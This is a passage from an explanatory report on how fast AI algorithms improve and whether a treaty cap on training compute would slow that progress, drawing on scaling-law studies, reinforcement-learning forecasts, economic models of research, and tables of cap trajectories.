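| 10^18 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 0.4 times |
| 10^20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 time |
| 10^21 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.6 times |
| 10^22 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 2.5 times |
| 10^24 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 6.3 times |
| 10^26 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 16 times |

An experiment at 10^20 FLOP would find no difference. At 10^21, B's excess loss is about 2 percent lower, which a researcher could easily put down to luck or better tuning. At 10^18, B looks worse, and a laboratory that tested only there would drop it. (The size of the gain also depends on where one starts counting. Gundlach and colleagues start from the older method's budget, which would make B's advantage 10 times at 10^26 instead of 16.)

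A careful laboratory would run both algorithms at several small sizes and compare the slopes. It could then predict that B would pull ahead, but only roughly by how much. If its estimate of B's exponent might be off by 0.005 in either direction, B's predicted advantage at 10^26 would range from 4 to 63 times. Extrapolating a hundredfold, from 10^22 to 10^24, is much more reliable than extrapolating a millionfold, because the same error in the slope has a smaller effect.

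Some improvements fade with scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites a paper on filtering training data. That paper reports that filtering improves models trained with little computation but becomes counterproductive when there is enough of it.

### A scaling rule that small experiments got wrong

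A developer with more computation must divide it between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI fitted scaling laws to a range of models and recommended using most of any added computation for a larger model. Under their rule, a developer with a hundred times more computation would make the model about 29 times larger and use only about 3.5 times more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and others at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow about equally, so the same developer would increase each roughly tenfold. Researchers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model that DeepMind trained with it.

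Gundlach and colleagues report that later researchers traced the mistake to three causes. Kaplan's models were small. His team did not count the embedding parameters, which turn pieces of text into numbers and make up a large part of a small model. It also gave every run a warm-up period of the same length, which takes up a larger share of a short run than of a long one.

Assuming that DeepMind's equation for the loss is correct, Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the computation a developer would waste by following the old rule. By this formula, the waste is about 1 percent at 10^19 FLOP and about 20 percent at 10^20. At 10^22 the developer would use 3.4 times as much computation as necessary, and at 10^24 about 18 times as much. The two rules almost coincide in the range that Kaplan's team tested, so the team's results there would not have exposed the error.

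Small experiments are only partly to blame, since a team could have counted all the parameters and adjusted the warm-up without any large runs. But a laboratory confined to small runs would have had little reason to look for these faults, because they would have done it almost no harm. The loss would have come later, when the laboratory could build large models again and planned them by the wrong rule. Gundlach and colleagues also caution that nobody knows which rule many developers followed, so the figures show only how large the loss could have been.

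### How much past progress depended on scale

In 2024 Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others estimated that better algorithms had cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They inferred this from the published results of many language models. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the figure from experiments on the individual improvements.

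They began with ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component and measure the effect. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they swapped modern components for older ones and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. No single component was worth a factor of two:

- a better-placed normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range, saved a factor of 1.87
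- a better optimiser, the rule that updates the parameters, saved 1.67
- a newer way of encoding the position of each word saved 1.44
- different schedules for the learning rate changed the result by less than 5 percent

The improvements also had a smaller combined effect than their separate effects would predict. The separate losses from reverting four components multiply to a factor of 3.55, but reverting all four at once caused a loss of only a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the original. Multiplying the results of separate small experiments will therefore overestimate the total.

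Gundlach and colleagues next compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one piece at a time and was a leading design before the transformer appeared in 2017. With all the tested improvements included, the transformer reached the same loss with 7.9 times less computation. They then included published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text (a factor of 2), better training data (3) and better ways of splitting text into pieces (1.6). Multiplied together, the factors came to about 76, hundreds of times less than 22,000.

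The rest of the gap seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained families of LSTMs, modern transformers, and transformers without most of the refinements made since 2017. The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTMs, 0.093 for the modern transformers and 0.089 for the older kind. The two transformer exponents are nearly equal, so the later refinements help about as much at every size. The LSTM exponent is lower, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times to 29 times within the experiments as the loss fell. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2017, the advantage is about 77 times.

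At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget they assume for 2023, the extrapolated gains are as follows.

| Change | Gain | Powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352 times | 2.55 |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times | 0.57 |
| Everything whose value does not depend on scale | 2.6 times | 0.41 |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 3.53 |

Because gains multiply, their shares have to be calculated from powers of ten, which add. The two scale-dependent changes account for 3.12 of the 3.53 powers of ten that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, or 88 percent. The full gain is 22,000-fold, or 4.34 powers of ten, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The two changes would account for about 72 percent of the 4.34.

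If this is right, part of what looked like steady progress from new ideas came from giving old ideas more computation. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose computing budgets grow each year. The efficiency of these models appears to improve by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at a factor of two.

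### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The evidence that small experiments understate large gains also comes from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final tests in three days on eight graphics processors. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, their largest transformer took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train. They extrapolate to a budget roughly 65,000 times larger.

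Over that distance, a small error in the slope makes a large difference. When they changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Their conclusion that the two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the reconstructed gains held throughout, so it is much more robust than the figure of 3,360.

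Tuning is a more serious worry than the fit. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might give LSTMs a steeper line. In a similar case, researchers long considered a simple optimiser called SGD inherently worse than Adam for training transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap. Some earlier studies also found that exponents hardly differ between designs.

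Other comparisons support the main result, at least over smaller ranges of computation. One put the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 20 to 50 times near 10^19 FLOP, and the 2024 estimate by Ho and Besiroglu's team put it at 60. Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated the scale-dependent share, because they gave mixture-of-experts models a constant gain of two. Forethought points to two papers in which that gain grows with computation, though they disagree about its size. One estimates 7 times at 10^22 FLOP, and the other 20 times at only 10^20.

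*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty. It estimated faster gains in algorithmic efficiency than earlier work had, though the results were broadly consistent. But developers trained those models while their budgets were growing quickly, so even a correct estimate may reveal little about how fast methods would have improved on a fixed budget.

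### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Gundlach and colleagues study only pre-training, the main training run on large amounts of text, and stop at 2023. Much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Early research used problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics.

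Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for a scaling law of this kind. (A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour.) The share of problems solved, R, can't rise above 100 percent, so they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score climbs. After testing many training methods on a model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers combined the best choices and fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run. The curve correctly forecast the score up to 100,000 GPU-hours. On a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate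 up to 45,000.

These forecasts extrapolate less than three times beyond the data, compared with 65,000 times for the pre-training estimate. They are still useful because reinforcement learning has often been a small part of total training compute. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours, on older chips, for the reinforcement learning of its R1-Zero model, or 3.75 percent of what it had used for pre-training. An academic or industrial team could study a stage of that size at full scale. Since then, the leading companies have sharply increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning, with a more than tenfold rise between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

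The early part of a run may not reveal where performance will level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) plotted performance against the logarithm of computation for the first 200 steps of two runs, then fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve to each. The fits were often almost identical, although the straight line predicts endless improvement and the S-shaped curve predicts a ceiling. When they continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computation, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but often missed for coding and planning.

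The best evidence on predicting a larger model from smaller ones comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained a family of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. A law fitted to the models of up to 32 billion parameters correctly predicted how efficiently the 72-billion model would learn. The same form of law also fitted a second family of models. Larger models learned more from the same computation, but the advantage grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. This is encouraging for a laboratory under a cap, though the predicted model was only a little more than twice the size of the largest one used to fit the law.

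### When small tests reject good methods

Khatri and colleagues found several choices that look worse in short runs but turn out better in long ones. Small batches of problems improve the score faster at first, but larger batches overtake them and reach a higher ceiling. Letting the model write longer answers also slows early progress but raises the final score. A researcher who compares only early scores would choose badly in both cases, so Khatri and colleagues advise fitting a curve to each method's scores and comparing the ceilings.

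Results from small models can mislead in the same way. Khatri and colleagues tested using more precise numbers in a model's last layer. This clearly helped the larger model but made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once they had combined it with their other improvements. A laboratory limited to the smaller size could reasonably have left it out.

At very small sizes, reinforcement learning may not work at all. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) tested it in fifteen configurations on two graphics processors. Models of roughly 400 million parameters improved on simple stories, while one with 70 million gained nothing or got worse in every domain. The models that improved could already write fluently. The study is tiny, and only three of its results were statistically significant, but a laboratory that tested a method only on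 the smallest model would have wrongly concluded that the method was useless.

Probability explains why there might be a threshold. Khatri and colleagues had the model attempt each problem 16 times. The model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, because there is no success to reinforce. A model that solves a problem once in ten tries has about an 81 percent chance of at least one success in 16, but a model that solves it once in a thousand tries has less than a 2 percent chance. So a method that looks powerful on a strong model can look worthless on a weak one.

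Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends strongly on scale, but finds no conclusive evidence. This is hard to test partly because the main value of reinforcement learning probably lies in improving a model on problems unlike those it trained on, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics barely helped with code or science and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues gave two models from different developers the same mathematical training, and on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

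## How much a compute cap would slow algorithmic progress

How long a cap on training computation remains effective depends on how quickly methods keep improving once laboratories can no longer run the largest experiments. No government has tried such a cap, so the evidence comes from the resources used for past innovations, AI companies' spending and economic models of research.

### How fast methods improve now

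The usual starting point is the threefold yearly gain that Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others estimated in 2024, which covers only pre-training. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) compare it with later estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year that try to cover every stage of development. They also report that Gundlach and colleagues found gains of 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

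In December 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms bring about a sixfold gain each year. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to measure how much capability scores rose with training computation when the methods stayed the same, and credited the rest of the rise in scores over time to better algorithms. The result depends heavily on the family. Llama 2 implied a fourfold gain each year and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold gain, and the full range ran from 1 to 50. They also estimated that algorithms alone would raise scores by about 0.3 units a year if training computation stayed fixed. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so progress would continue at roughly half speed if research went on as before.

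*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold for algorithmic progress. The top figure matches an online post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which concerns how quickly developers can reduce the resources needed to match a capability level others have already reached. The post's author accepted that newer models may be tuned to the tests and that test questions may leak into training data over time, both of which would inflate the estimate. Catch-up progress is still the right measure for a cap, because a cap fails when a small run can match a model that once needed a large one.

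### What past innovations cost to find

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computation went into developing methods that AI developers adopted. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published its draft treaty a few months later. He chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their training in detail, and traced 36 pre-training innovations in them and their predecessors. For each innovation, he used the original paper to add up the FLOP its researchers used to train models, and noted the speed of their hardware.

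Many of the compute totals are small by current standards. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. The 10^24 FLOP limit in the 2025 draft treaty is about 25,000 times that amount.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible amount of computation. Many of these are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so their inventors could show that the results stayed the same without training a whole model, though they did need many chips for a short time. For ZeRO, a method of spreading a large model across many machines, researchers used hardware capable of 50,000 trillion FLOP per second, equivalent to about 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A limit on hardware might have stopped ZeRO even though a limit on total FLOP would not have.

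Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various caps. His FLOP caps limit a laboratory's total computation over a period, not the size of each run. About half of the innovations would have been possible with the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, usually estimated at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. About half would also have been possible on eight H100 chips. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

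That conclusion may not last. Among innovations that needed more than negligible computation, the FLOP used for each grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold. Computing speed per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money. If these trends continue to 2028, the median such innovation will take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will be about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow research, though they would still be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train the leading models of 2025. But the trend may partly reflect supply, since laboratories with more chips usually find uses for them.

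His estimates have several gaps that make research look cheaper than it was:

- He counted only published successes, not the failed experiments behind them.
- He counted only the first paper on each method, though later teams often spent more to show that it worked at scale.
- He left out the earlier research on which each paper built.
- He could not include methods that companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep secret.
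- He left out post-training, which has since become much more expensive.

However, the researchers in Barnett's sample had little reason to save compute. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and keep the same chips busy for longer. Barnett therefore treats his totals as a lower bound on the compute they used, but not on the compute they needed.

Counting innovations also weights them equally, though a few matter far more than the rest. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gains they could reconstruct to the transformer and a better scaling rule. The experiments in the transformer paper would have been allowed under any cap proposed so far, but much of the transformer's advantage appears only in large runs. A strict cap in 2017 would therefore have allowed the discovery but prevented a large part of its benefit.

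*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) used small transformers to compare algorithmic improvements that depend on scale with those that don't. The improvements that don't depend on scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. The scale-dependent ones made the smallest models worse than the baseline, but matched it as the models grew. The paper concludes that hardware limits could slow progress but not prevent it. That is fair for improvements that don't depend on scale, but the models were too small to show how much progress a cap would prevent by blocking those that do.

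### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A laboratory that loses computation can hire more people to think harder about each experiment. Whether this works depends on how easily labour can take the place of computation. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the choices of AI companies. They begin with an equation for the growth of A, the quality of a laboratory's algorithms:

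growth of A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here K is research computation, L is research labour and F combines them into a single quantity, research effort. The exponent φ shows whether better algorithms make further progress easier or harder, λ allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work, and θ is a constant. For F they use a standard formula from economics:

F(K, L) = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

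The weight γ sets how much computation counts relative to labour. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, computation and labour are substitutes, so plenty of one can largely make up for a lack of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements. At zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like the frame and wheels of a bicycle, so extra labour achieves nothing without extra computation.

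A company that keeps its costs down will buy more computation per researcher when computation gets cheaper relative to wages. The size of that response reveals σ:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of computation) + a constant

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As the price of a FLOP fell sharply relative to wages, the companies spent a larger share of their research money on compute. They were substituting compute for labor, so Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, was high, at 2.58.

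They then tried a version in which raw computation is the wrong thing to count. As the largest models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. So Whitfill and Wu replaced K with N, the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that a laboratory can afford:

N = x × K / T

T is the computation used for training, and x is the benefit of learning from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they could not easily do without them. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which makes the two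 inputs near-perfect complements.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes N constant, and they admit that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. An error in the ratio would distort the estimates only if the true ratio changed over the years.

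The first estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computation another way, σ dropped from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which implies complements. They still describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. Both also co-wrote Cunningham's paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

Each version has implications for a cap, although neither was designed to study one. The table sets research effort before the cap at 1 and assumes that computation and labour start with equal weight.

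| What the cap does | Effort if raw computation counts (σ = 2.58) | Effort if near-full-size experiments count (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the largest run tenfold but leaves research computation alone | 1 | 1 |
| Cuts research computation tenfold but leaves the largest run alone | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Cuts both tenfold | 0.46 | 1 |

A limit on each run does not reduce research effort in either version. If a cap instead cuts research computation alone, a laboratory in the first version could return to its old level of effort with about 2.5 times as many researchers, but in the second version no number of researchers would help.

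The bottom row is less intuitive because the second version, which people usually cite as a reason to think computation is essential, implies that research would continue at full speed if experiments and final runs shrank together. That conclusion assumes that improvements are as easy to find for small models as for large ones. The slower rate that Gundlach and colleagues report for small models is a reason to doubt this.

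### If research computation stopped growing

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker made the stronger assumption that research progress depends only on experiment compute. They forecast the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes people. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon for 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's compute also grew at a steady rate.

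Their equation for algorithms resembles Whitfill and Wu's without the labour:

growth of A is proportional to A^(1−β) × K^λ

The larger β is, the faster new ideas become harder to find. If K grows at a steady percentage rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Halving the growth of all research and training computation would then halve the growth of the time horizon.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. This slowdown would delay the date when models can complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability from 2029 to 2033. For 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

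As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods stayed nearly the same. Time horizons rose with training computation roughly as the theory requires. They consider the result consistent with their theory but not decisive, because the comparison covers only two families and the gains may flatten for the largest models.

Their forecast is about slower growth in computation, but the same equation can also describe a freeze. If K stays constant, algorithms keep improving but by a smaller percentage each year. Setting A to 1 at the start, with an initial growth rate g, gives

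A after t years = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

Cunningham and colleagues roughly calibrate λ/β to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research resources both grew about threefold a year. This does not determine β itself, so the table gives results for two values. Each figure is how many times more efficient algorithms become in three years.

| Research computation | β = λ = 1 | β = λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
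| Keeps tripling every year | 27 | 27 |
| Frozen at today's level | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Cut tenfold, then frozen | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Measured on a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress over three years would continue at 44 to 59 percent of its previous rate if research computation were frozen. A tenfold cut would slow it much more. These illustrative figures leave out researchers, so they probably overstate how much a freeze would slow progress. A limit on the size of each run would have no effect in this model as long as total research computation kept growing. The 2025 draft's proposed ceiling on chip production comes closer to a freeze.

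### Laboratories short of chips

American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so DeepSeek offers some evidence about progress during a real shortage. Barnett thinks such controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states probably already have enough chips for current research. Of the 17 innovations he traced for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed five itself. He warns that companies tend to cite their own work, so this share may be too high.

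The other twelve came from elsewhere. A company that is short of chips can adopt methods that better-equipped laboratories have published, but a worldwide cap would leave no such laboratories to learn from. DeepSeek's shortage was also mild compared with the limits in the proposed treaties. Its R1 model used about four times as much compute as the 2025 draft would allow. DeepSeek's success therefore suggests that a moderate shortage does not stop progress, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of a strict cap.

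Work on very small models is closer to what a strict cap would permit. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Training such a model would need far less computation than the proposed limits allow. Some of those methods may have come from laboratories working at larger scale, so progress might be slower if everyone had to work on small models.

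Cunningham and colleagues offer two explanations for why past gains were largest at large scale. The first is that improvements only help when there is enough computation to use them. In an extreme version of that model, capability stagnates once training computation stops growing, however good the algorithms become. The second is that researchers looked for methods that suited large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Under a lasting limit, they might instead find methods that make ever better use of small runs. The GPT-2 figure somewhat supports the second explanation, because small-scale research has produced gains even while most of the money went to large models.

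### What AI researchers would change

AI systems now do part of the research that improves them. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. These systems use inference, which a cap on training runs would not restrict, so they would help a laboratory get more from its permitted experiments. If the cap covered total computation instead, any computation they used would be unavailable for experiments.

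Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI has become useful enough to accelerate its own progress with no growth in human labour or training computation, the situation a strict cap would create. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and found that acceleration would require each extra point to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic staff reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 percent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), below the 15 percent needed.

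This falls short of the threshold even though the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising and do not rule out crossing the threshold in the near future. A cap on training compute would then no longer keep progress from speeding up, although shortages of experiment compute or data still might.

Two tests suggest that AI researchers can so far replace only some of the missing experiments. In a METR study published in July 2026, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt. Returns on spending for human labour diminished much more slowly.

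*TasteVal* (October 2026) tested how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments. Claude Opus 5.0 got more from its experiments when it could spend more inference on thinking. The most elaborate set-up used computation 1.38 times as efficiently as the model's ordinary maximum setting, at 53 percent higher total cost. The uncertainty range for that ratio is 0.86 to 2.18, so the elaborate set-up may have given no advantage.

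Adding more AI researchers also has limits. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains that some computations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten any of them. Researchers must also divide up the work and learn from one another's results, so a million copies of one AI system could waste much of their effort on the same ideas. These constraints matter for a cap on each run because a laboratory would have to replace one large experiment with many small ones. Trammell thinks better tools for coordinating AI agents could raise the limit on useful parallel work, but nobody has measured how quickly.

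Other recent work leaves the question open. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that software alone could not make AI progress explosive if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that it is unclear whether they have to. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models automated research but deliberately leaves out shortages of experiment and training compute, so its results do not apply to a cap. A central question in Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones.

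### How fast a cap would have to fall

To keep the largest legal run from achieving more each year, governments would have to divide the cap by A, the gain in efficiency since the cap took effect. Suppose the cap starts at 10^24 FLOP and efficiency triples each year. After three years A is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so the cap must fall to 10^24 / 27, or about 4 × 10^22 FLOP.

If the cap itself halves the logarithmic rate of progress, efficiency grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, each year. After three years A is 5.2, and a cap of about 2 × 10^23 is low enough. With sixfold annual growth, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the cap must be about 5 × 10^21, or 7 × 10^22 if the logarithmic rate halves. The table also includes the lowest and highest estimates given above.

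| Yearly gain in efficiency before the cap | Cap after three years if progress continues | Cap after three years if the logarithmic rate halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.0 × 10^23 | 5.4 × 10^23 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^22 | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^21 | 6.8 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^18 | 2.2 × 10^21 |

Halving the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress doubles the time before the cap has to fall to any given level. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a cap of 10^24 would have to fall to 10^22, the 2025 draft's threshold for monitoring, in about 2.6 years. At half that logarithmic rate, it would take 5.1 years. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose its limits, it allowed for algorithmic progress before the treaty takes effect, but later progress would still weaken them.

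These calculations assume that gains carry over to small scales, so that a method that cuts the computation in a 10^25 FLOP run by five sixths does the same in a 10^22 FLOP run. Ho and colleagues made the same assumption because they had too little data to test it, and they note that progress might be faster at 10^25 than at 10^21. If so, a cap could fall more slowly than their sixfold rate implies. The 1.5-fold row shows how it would fall if Gundlach and colleagues' rate for small models is right. The 2.5-fold gain in matching GPT-2 suggests a faster fall than that, close to the threefold row.

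Negotiators would have to choose a rate before they knew which estimate was right. After three years, a government that accepted the estimate of threefold annual progress would want a cap eight times higher than one that accepted the sixfold estimate. The dispute over Soviet yields involved a smaller error, about threefold, and measurements at the test sites did much to settle it. Measuring algorithmic progress would be harder, because companies keep their best methods secret and the cap itself would change the rate of progress.
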